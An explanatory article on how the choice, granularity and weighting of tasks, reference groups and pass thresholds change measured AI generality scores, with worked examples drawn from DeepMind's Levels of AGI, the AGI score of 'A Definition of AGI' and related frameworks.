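# How the division of work into tasks changes measured AI generality and competence

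## What a human-percentile rating is made of

A human-percentile rating gives the share of people in a comparison group that an AI system outperforms. A system at the 50th percentile for translation, for example, translates better than half of the group. The format comes from educational and psychological testing, where it compares one person's score on one test with other people's scores. Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, use it to make a much broader claim, such as "this system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks". Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, relies on percentiles of this kind.

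A human-percentile rating combines performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a set level of performance. Saying that a system reaches that level on "most" tasks requires counting tasks, and nobody can do that without first deciding where one task ends and the next begins. Two careful analysts who divide the same job differently can therefore test the same system, agree about its strengths and weaknesses, and still publish very different ratings.

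Anyone who builds a rating makes five choices: which tasks to list, which people to compare the system with, how to score each task, what score counts as a pass, and how to combine the results. An imaginary 100-hour office job shows what each choice does. It consists of 10 hours of drafting documents, 30 of accounts and 60 of client work. Compared with people who hold the same job, an AI system is at the 70th percentile in drafting, the 66th in accounts and the 40th in client work, so it beats the median worker only at drafting and accounts.

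### The five choices

Economists and AI researchers mean different things by "task". *A unified conceptual framework of tasks, skills and competences* (Rodrigues, Fernández-Macías and Sostero, 2021) defines it as a discrete unit of work that helps to produce some economic output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs. An arithmetic question already fits this second definition, but "client work" fits it only after someone decides which letters, calls and complaints to include as inputs and what a good response looks like. Both uses fit a broader definition of a task as a unit of work or testing that receives one score.

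Granularity is how finely someone divides the work. In examples from Rodrigues and colleagues, a task can be as small as fastening a screw or writing an email, or as large as factory assembly or managing correspondence, and at the limit the whole economy could count as one task. They call the level arbitrary and say that it depends on what the researcher wants to find out. It also depends on how employers divide work. Under Taylorism, a school of management that broke jobs into small standard operations, firms divided work partly to control workers and reduce wages. A task list copied from such a firm would be long for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Many analysts use existing lists, often from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and so adopt divisions that other people chose.

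The reference group is the set of people whose scores define the percentiles. The office system's drafts might beat those of 90% of randomly chosen adults but only 70% of people who draft documents for a living. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that AI researchers often compare systems with whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. They collect results that seem to conflict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70% and leading models had reached 85–88%. In evaluations of AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, the best systems reached 50–70% of human performance. They attribute part of the conflict to the mix of tasks and the sample of humans. They propose the whole world's population as a common reference. On a base-ten version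 of their scale, a question that one person in a hundred could answer has difficulty level 2, and one that one in a thousand could answer has level 3. The resulting norms are estimates, because no test has sampled the whole world and they use a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took the test.

Scoring a response requires deciding what makes it good. Carro and colleagues separate the criterion, such as correctness or fluency, from the metric, the mathematical function that measures it. An AI system that writes a letter in ten seconds would outrank every human drafter on speed, whatever its percentile on quality. The office ratings here are for quality.

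The threshold is the score at which a task counts as passed. In the office example, it is the median. If it were the 75th percentile, the system would pass no tasks. Counting passes also discards how far each score is from the threshold. With the median as the threshold, a task at the 51st percentile counts the same as one at the 99th.

To combine the task results into a rating, the analyst must choose weights, which set how much each task counts in the total. In a household, counting each chore once gives the yearly tax return the same weight as cooking dinner. Weighting by frequency gives dinner hundreds of times more weight than the tax return, while weighting by money might give the tax return the most weight. The rating is the combined weight of the passed tasks divided by the combined weight of all tasks.

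### One job, several scores

If each task counts equally, the office system passes two of three tasks, or 67%. Another analyst might find "drafting" too broad and split it into eight tasks, one for each kind of document. If the system beats the median worker at all eight, it passes nine of ten tasks, or 90%. A third analyst might keep drafting as one task but split client work into eight, by type of enquiry. If the system fails all eight, it passes two of ten, or 20%.

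| How the analyst lists the job | Tasks passed | By number | By hours | By revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, accounts, client work | 2 of 3 | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Drafting divided into eight | 9 of 10 | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Client work divided into eight | 2 of 10 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The choice of eight is arbitrary. If drafting is split into *n* parts, the score by number is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches 100% as *n* grows. If client work is split into *m* parts instead, the score is 2/(*m* + 2), which approaches zero as *m* grows. An analyst who knows a system's strengths in detail but its weaknesses only in outline will tend to split the strengths into more tasks and unintentionally overrate the system, and an analyst with the opposite knowledge can just as easily underrate it.

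Weighting tasks by hours keeps the score from depending on how finely the job is divided. Eight drafting tasks still total 10 hours and eight client tasks still total 60, so the system scores 40% on every list. Weighting by revenue has the same effect, because revenue also adds up across tasks. If client work earns 80% of revenue, the system scores 20% on every list. A manager planning staff time would use the 40%, while an owner interested in income would use the 20%. But the owner must first decide how much revenue to credit to accounts, which clients never see but the firm needs in order to send invoices.

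Gaps of this size occur in real occupations. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) reanalyses one occupation using labels from Eloundou and colleagues, who classed tasks as "exposed" if AI could greatly speed them up at equal quality. Under their weighting, which counts each core task as 1 and each supplemental task as 0.5, 44% of the occupation's tasks are exposed. The paper estimates that these tasks take up only 16% of working time. It multiplies how often workers do each task by how long one instance takes, and requires the products for each occupation to add up to a typical workday.

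An hour-weighted score is based on how people divide their time now, so it becomes outdated when the job changes. If the firm hands drafting and accounts to the system, next year's time survey will include only client work, and the same system will score 0% on the job that remains.

### When one task contains both passes and failures

Dividing a task leaves the hour-weighted total unchanged only if every part gets the same pass or fail result as the whole. Client work is unlikely to be that uniform. Suppose 20 of its 60 hours go to routine emails, where the system is at the 80th percentile, and 40 go to meetings and negotiation, where it is at the 20th. The time-weighted average is 40, which is below the median threshold, so client work fails as a single task. If each part is rated separately, the emails pass, and the total for the job rises from 40% to 60%.

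Dividing the accounts work, by contrast, can lower the total. If 18 of its 30 hours are bookkeeping, at the 90th percentile, and 12 are tracing unexplained discrepancies, at the 30th, the average is 66 and all 30 hours pass. When the two are rated separately, the tracing fails, and the job's total falls to 28% if client work is left whole. If client work is divided too, the total is 48%. If the whole job is rated as one task, the average over all 100 hours is 50.8, just above the median, so the job passes and the system scores 100%.

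Averaging percentiles in this way only approximates a whole-job percentile, because percentiles are ranks. If scores on two unrelated tests each follow a bell curve, a system at the 70th percentile on both would be at about the 77th percentile for the average of the two scores, since few people do well on both. Calculating the actual whole-job percentile would require people's results on the whole job.

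The threshold should be applied before merging if the parts can be assigned separately, and after merging if they can't. If the firm can send routine emails to the system and keep the meetings for its staff, those 20 hours should count as a pass. If the negotiator needs to have read the emails, a separate pass overstates what the system can take over. However, merging first lets excellent bookkeeping make up for poor tracing of errors. This property of a combined score is called compensability, and it is a drawback for a client whose payment has gone missing, who needs the error traced.

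### Why uneven ability makes the choices matter

Most of these difficulties would disappear for a system equally good at everything, because it would pass every task or none, and any division or weighting of tasks would give the same total. Current AI is very uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called its capabilities "jagged" because leading systems could generate code and answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer workflows. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

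Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge. The pylons represent what a model knows, and the planks between them represent its guesses, which become less reliable as the span gets longer. One span is 2 metres long and the other is 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If both spans were 5 metres, both averages would be 5. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the averages to 2.5 and 3.4, but the second average is still 36% larger than the first. Improving a system can therefore leave the proportional gap between two weightings unchanged. The walker in this example cannot choose a route, but users who learn where the short spans are can keep to them, so the 6.8 figure is too pessimistic for those users.

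This kind of unevenness exists within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. A list of nine monitoring tasks and one coding task of that type would average about 74%, while a list of one monitoring task and nine of those coding tasks would average about 30%.

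Moving from equal weights to any other set changes an average by exactly the product of three numbers: the correlation between weights and scores, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and the standard deviation of the scores. For the three office tasks, with a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the product is −0.92 × 0.62 × 0.47, or about −0.27, which is the drop from 67% to 40%. If all the scores are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so the weights have no effect.

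Reweighting tasks changes the total much less when their scores are close together. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scores the duties in a British Civil Service job advert for exposure to AI, on a graded scale with no pass mark, and finds a standard deviation of 0.18. Equal weights give the job a total of 0.433. Because adverts tend to list duties in order of importance, the main estimate gives each duty three-quarters of the weight of the one before it, which raises the total to 0.444. Halving the weight at each step raises it to 0.493, only 0.06 above the equal-weight total. Steeper weights raise the total because the most automatable duty is listed first. A pass mark could have made the total far more sensitive to the weights, because duties just above and just below the mark would score 1 and 0.

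Even when the list of tasks is fixed, an AI's performance can vary within a single task. A model may pass "Reconcile the accounts" with twenty entries and fail it with two thousand. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) gathers findings that performance can collapse as problems get harder, that extra computation can lower accuracy, and that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones.

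Testing more systems does not remove the problem, because their capability profiles are similar. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for a set of AI systems and finds that their order from strongest to weakest is largely the same in each system. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition are among the strongest. Action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. A task list heavy in language work would therefore raise the ratings of all these systems together, and comparing the systems with one another would not reveal it.

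## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: percentiles over "most tasks"

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI classify AI systems by both performance and generality. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), after comparing nine existing definitions of AGI. They published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025, renaming Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The examples in their table date from 2023 or earlier.

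| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
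| 4: Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet |

A narrow system handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

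In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, such as mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. They therefore put the models at Level 1 overall. These tasks vary greatly in breadth, from "short essay writing", which is a single kind of assignment, to "mathematical abilities", which range from school arithmetic to research. If someone had listed emails, summaries, cover letters and speeches separately and kept mathematics as one entry, the same models could have reached Level 2 with the same test results.

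### Degrees of generality

The table has no column between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scheme a valuable starting point but object that generality is a matter of degree, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose six levels:

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
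|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | one specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | |

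This scale separates systems that share a column in the DeepMind table. AlphaGo plays only Go, while its successor AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, so AlphaZero would move up to G.2. The scale counts domains instead of tasks, but someone still has to decide where each domain ends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as one domain that contains a bundle of tasks. An analyst who treated recognising pedestrians, planning a route and applying traffic law as separate domains could put the same car at G.3. The scale also has no percentiles and sets no threshold for the "mastery" or successful operation it requires, so it could supplement the DeepMind performance levels but not replace them.

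### Which tasks, and how many of them

Morris and colleagues list three open questions about their generality scale: which tasks to test, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some tasks are compulsory. They do not propose a benchmark, because they consider developing one immensely complex and want people from many organisations and disciplines to take part.

"Levels of AGI" argues that nobody could list everything a sufficiently general intelligence can do, so it proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. How the testers choose the new tasks would then affect the score. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 tasks, and the testers add 20 more that target its weak points. If it passes 5 of these, its score falls from 90% to 79% (95 of 120), although the system has not changed. If the testers instead added 20 variations on tasks it already passes, and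 it passed them all, its score would rise to 92% (110 of 120).

"Levels of AGI" also leaves to future research the exact proportion of tasks a system must pass, such as 90%. It suggests that the figure should be very high but probably below 100%, because broad but imperfect generality would already have large effects, and individual people are generally intelligent without performing consistently at every task. It adds that at some point the remaining failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

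These are good reasons for a pass mark below 100%, but they do not explain why there should be none. A better reason to have none is that a percentage means little until someone has settled the list of tasks.

*Levels of AGI* doesn't fix the proportion of tasks a system must pass, so it supports several verdicts on the same system. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 tasks. *Levels of AGI* says in one passage that passing the majority of the benchmark is enough for practical purposes, which would make this system Competent. But it also expects the required share to be "very high", which 70% is not. It adds that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, and the 30 failures might well include some of these.

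A system's level would also depend on whether any tasks were compulsory. Morris and colleagues particularly emphasize learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think and want. If learning new skills were compulsory, a system that failed it would miss the level even if it passed the other 99 tasks. Dividing an ordinary task can raise or lower a score, but dividing a compulsory one can only make the test harder, provided the comparison group stays the same. For example, if learning new skills were split into learning by instruction, by watching and by practice, a system would have to pass all three.

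*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more radical objection that there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities, so "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition of AGI. People would not pass a formal test of generality either, because they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, and their abilities fit the narrow range of tasks that their environment and culture present. This is a serious problem for a theory of intelligence but a smaller one for a rating scheme. School examinations have no canonical list of questions either, but they are still useful because examiners publish a syllabus, which the Levels of AGI do not yet have.

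### Who counts as skilled

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the test allows. In the Levels of AGI, the choice of humans depends on the choice of tasks.

Levels 2 to 4 compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The rule is sensible, because outperforming people who never learned the language would prove very little. But it makes the comparison group depend on how the task is named. A system would be compared with doctors if the task were called "medicine" and with radiologists if it were called "reading chest X-rays".

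Suppose doctors in general average 60 points on a set of chest X-rays, with a standard deviation of 15, and radiologists average 85, with a standard deviation of 5. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a system that scores 80 beats about 91% of doctors and about 16% of radiologists. It rates as Expert when compared with doctors in general, but below Competent when compared with radiologists.

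Dividing work more finely can also weaken the comparison group. Preparing a contract is a lawyer's job, but any literate adult can check one for spelling mistakes. Lawyers probably proofread better than most people, so a system that is average among lawyers at proofreading would get a higher percentile if proofreading were a separate task and the system were compared with all literate adults.

"Levels of AGI" does not always compare systems with skilled adults, as the definition in its table requires. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better images than most people can draw, but the skilled adults for drawing are presumably people who can draw well. The paper also notes that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that got the best out of it. A system's percentile therefore depends on who operates it as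 well as on whom it is compared with.

An AI's percentile also depends on the tools its human comparison group uses. *Levels of AGI* suggests that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a person whose car has modern driver-assistance features, since that is the realistic alternative. Giving the human drivers better tools would lower the self-driving car's percentile without any change in how it drives.

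### What happens when tasks are merged

Merging several tasks into one changes a system's percentile even if the comparison group stays the same. The size of the change depends on how strongly people's scores on those tasks are correlated.

Put each task on a scale where the average person scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A system that scores *z* on each of *k* equally weighted tasks has a total of *kz*. If the average correlation between people's scores on two tasks is *r*, the variance of people's totals is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The first term comes from the tasks themselves and the second from the correlations between them. Dividing the system's total by the standard deviation of people's totals gives its position on the merged task:

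composite score = *z* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

Unless people's scores are perfectly correlated, the square root is greater than 1, so merging the tasks moves the system further from the median. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.64. A system at the 84th percentile on every task is rated Competent on each and has a *z* of about 1. Its composite score on the merged task is therefore about 1.64, which is the 95th percentile, or Expert, if scores follow a bell curve.

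With these figures, a system needs to reach only about the 78th percentile on each task to be Expert overall, and about the 92nd to be Exceptional. The overall percentile depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.6, the system at the 84th percentile would rise only to the 89th, just short of Expert, whereas with no correlation it would reach the 99.9th.

Merging tasks can exaggerate strengths, hide failures, or lower a rating. The examples below all use ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3.

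| Percentiles on the ten separate tasks | Tasks passed at the median | Percentile when merged |
|---|---|---|
| 84th on all ten | 10 | 95th |
| 40th on all ten | 0 | 34th |
| 99th on five, 10th on five | 5 | 80th |
| 55th on seven, 2nd on three | 7 | 19th |

The system in the third row passes only half of the tasks, which is not "most", but it scores well above the threshold for Competent on the merged task. The system in the last row passes seven of the ten tasks, but its three very low scores pull it far below the median on the merged task.

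Psychologists call this pattern in intelligence tests the composite score extremity effect. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average of Their Parts?*, explains it for users of the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a set of ability tests with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 70 on both tests of visual processing gets a combined score of about 65, and someone with scores of 119 and 121 might get 124. For seven tests with an average correlation of about 0.35, Schneider calculates that an average of 70 could become a composite of 55, which matches the formula above. The battery's own scoring method gives a less extreme result when the examinee scores exactly 70 on all seven tests of general intellectual ability, about 61, with a range from 50 to 65 depending on age and the pattern of scores.

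Schneider shows that these scores are correct, though some psychologists suspected a fault in the scoring software. The scores describe how unusual a whole set of results is. Children who score 70 on one vocabulary test average 78 on a second, so a child who scores 70 on both is rarer than either score indicates. Similarly, an athlete who comes second in all ten events of a decathlon will probably win it. Schneider therefore recommends a proper composite over a simple average when an organisation uses a cut-off score, because averaging would put some people on the wrong side of it.

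The same argument supports using a composite score for AI if the aim is to find out how rare a system's overall ability would be among people. But the Levels of AGI are meant to show how many tasks a system does well. For that purpose, the 80th percentile in the third row would be misleading, because the system does half of those tasks worse than nine in ten skilled people.

The correlation also depends on which people are in the reference group. Skilled people usually differ less in general ability than the public does, which tends to weaken the correlations between their scores. Merging tasks could therefore change a system's percentile more among skilled adults than among all adults, even if its percentiles on the separate tasks were the same in both groups.

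### Ten faculties and one group of people

Reporting the results separately avoids these effects. Morris and colleagues recommended that each model's documentation show its mixture of performance levels. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed profiles and metrics for describing how uneven a model's abilities are. A second Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), makes a profile its main result. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten abilities, but adds up their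 scores to give a single AGI score.

Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school diploma). For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of these adults that each system outperforms.

Using one sample for everything prevents the X-ray problem, because the reference group no longer changes when someone renames or divides a task. It also means that the new percentiles can't be compared with the old ones. The framework places medical, legal and coding knowledge under memory. Few people in a representative sample are doctors, so a system with the medical knowledge of an average doctor would be perhaps at the 98th percentile of the sample, though only at the 50th among doctors.

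The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of any single faculty, by the definition of a median, and it is also true of the ten-faculty composite. But the people the system beats at reasoning are not all the same people it beats at memory or planning.

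If people's scores on the ten faculties had a correlation of 0.3, only about 4% of people would be below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on each faculty would match only those people in every faculty, and everyone else would be better than it at something. Likewise, about 4% of people would be above the median on all ten. The statement therefore overstates how many people the system could fully replace, and understates how unusual such an all-rounder would be among humans. Both figures would be 13% if the correlation were 0.6, and one person in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated.

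To match half of the sample on all ten faculties at once, the system would have to be at about the 90th percentile on each. The paper's claim that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample is more accurate. At a correlation of 0.3 between faculties, about 92% of people would not beat such a system on any faculty. The paper also considers requiring a system to equal the best human score on every faculty, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Level 5 of the older scheme, which requires a system to outperform all humans, has the same difficulty.

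The profile has no overall score, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give reasoning relative to memory. But testers must make a similar decision within each faculty, because they have to combine many tests into one percentile. The paper mentions simple aggregation of the test results and the more sophisticated item response models, which estimate ability from performance on individual questions, but does not choose between them.

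A system's perception score could depend heavily on how its abilities are weighted. Excluding the combination of different senses, the framework lists 13 visual abilities, 11 auditory and 4 for text. Suppose a system is at the 98th percentile on every text ability and the 31st on everything else. If each of the 28 abilities counts equally, text makes up a seventh of the total, and the system falls below the human median for perception. If vision, hearing and text each count for a third, it is above the median. Under the framework's interpretation of profiles, only the first result is a significant cognitive weakness.

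The list also counts some abilities more than once. Language comprehension appears under vision (as reading), hearing (as listening) and text. Planning is listed under executive functions, but problem solving also relies heavily on it, so a system that plans badly could fall below the median in two of the ten faculties.

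## The AGI score with ten equally weighted abilities

The AGI score gives an AI system a single mark from 0% to 100%. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed it in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, which counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score is the sum of the points a system earns for ten abilities, with 100 points available for performing at the level of such an adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 57 points, so it scored 57%. Unlike the ratings in Google DeepMind's schemes, the score is not a percentile, so GPT-5 did not necessarily outperform 57% of people.

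The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. The AGI score assigns 10 points to each of its ten broad abilities and divides those points among narrower abilities, unequally for seven of the ten.

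| Ability | Parts and their maximum points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
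| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between them 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | phonetic coding 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
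| Speed | ten tests, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage means keeping new information from one session to the next, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without inventing facts.

The total also depends on the weights inside each ability. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 auditory points despite scoring zero on three of the five parts, because the other two, speech recognition and voice, are worth 7 points together. If all five parts counted equally, its auditory score would be 33% instead of 60%. Weighting the parts equally within every ability would lower its total score to 53%.

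*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so graders may disagree. For example, GPT-5 received no point for adaptation, which the paper illustrates with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person works out a hidden sorting rule after being told "right" or "wrong" for each attempt. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later found that GPT-5 could do this kind of test, completing six rules at the easy level and eight in another version. Giving GPT-5 the point would raise its total to 58%.

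OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times, but in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it runs inside an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. Whether to count the harness's help is a choice about what to test. If a harness that kept notes between sessions earned all ten storage points, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 67% with no change to the model. *A Definition of AGI* calls some workarounds, such as using very long prompts in place of lasting memory, "capability contortions" that hide a weakness.

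### Regrouping the ten abilities

Each ability counts equally, so merging two of them halves their combined weight relative to the others. GPT-5 scored 0% on memory storage and 40% on retrieval. Merging these into one ability with a score of 20% would raise the average across the remaining nine abilities to 61%. Merging general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would instead lower the average. GPT-5 scored 90%, 100% and 100% on these, so the merged ability would score 97% but count once instead of three times, and the average across the remaining eight abilities would be 47%.

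| Entries on the list, each weighted equally | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten published abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
| Both of these changes | 19% | 51% |
| Memory merged, speed split in two | 28% | 58% |

CHC theory offers some support for merging memory storage and memory retrieval. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the AGI scores to model how AI might affect human thinking. It compares the ten abilities with a list of 16 by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI score. McGrew's list has a single ability called long-term storage and retrieval, which the paper describes as the older, combined version. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) also treats the two as one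 CHC ability, but defends separating them, arguing that storage and retrieval are different processes. This is a good reason to separate them when measuring AI, since GPT-5 could do some retrieval but no storage.

Merging the three kinds of learned knowledge has weaker support. McGrew lists reading and writing as one broad ability and quantitative knowledge as another. But Raymond Cattell's earlier theory, one of the sources of CHC, had only two broad abilities: fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skills gained through learning). Jolakoski and colleagues place all three kinds of knowledge under crystallized intelligence, though they call this a simplification for their model. The AGI score's website also has a heading called "Acquired Knowledge".

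Using McGrew's list could leave GPT-5's total almost unchanged. Without its six sensory, physical and specialist abilities, the list still has ten, but memory is one ability and speed is split into processing speed and reaction speed. GPT-5's three speed points all came from the reading, writing and arithmetic tests. If those tests are grouped with the two perceptual tests under processing speed, and the other five are placed under reaction speed, GPT-5 scores 60% on processing speed and 0% on reaction speed. Its total is then 58%, almost the published figure, because merging memory removes one zero and splitting speed adds another.

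With only two groups, the placement of memory matters even more. Jolakoski and colleagues leave out vision and hearing and put both memory abilities under crystallized intelligence. GPT-5 then scores 46.7% for fluid and 66.0% for crystallized intelligence, an average of 56%. Moving the memory abilities to the fluid group changes the two scores to 36.0% and 96.7%, and the average to 66%. Dropping the memory abilities altogether raises the average to 72%. Their own measure, which compares the model with a human baseline, rises similarly, from 0.54 to 0.66 with the move and to 0.72 without the memory abilities.

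GPT-5's total score ranges from 47% to 61% across the rows of the table, but its lead over GPT-4 stays between 28 and 33 points. The evidence for large progress between 2023 and 2025 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular distance from AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* gives each ability 10% "to prioritize breadth", and acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights stop a system from getting a high total through one or two strengths. Taking the list from outside AI also gives some protection against choosing abilities to suit a model. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can drop a model's weak areas after seeing its results without openly revising the scheme. But the theory behind the list supplies no weights for AI, and its different versions support different lists, so the kind of breadth that equal weights reward depends on how the chosen list divides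 abilities.

### Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses

An ordinary average is fully compensatory: ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because people need working memory to reason and lasting memory to learn. The measure replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean, whose formula contains an adjustable exponent *p*:

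mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The generalized mean raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to low scores. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, is used instead.

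Suppose a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another. Its ordinary average is 62.5. With *p* = 0.5, the square roots are 10 and 5, their average is 7.5, and squaring that gives 56.25. The geometric mean is √(100 × 25) = 50. With *p* = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, 40. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 25, and the higher score has less and less effect.

Fourati applies the method to GPT-5 with *p* from 1 down to −1 and averages the results over that range to get a summary score.

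| Exponent | GPT-5 as published by Fourati | GPT-5 with a floor of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 39% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 9% |
| Summary over the range | 24% | 36% |

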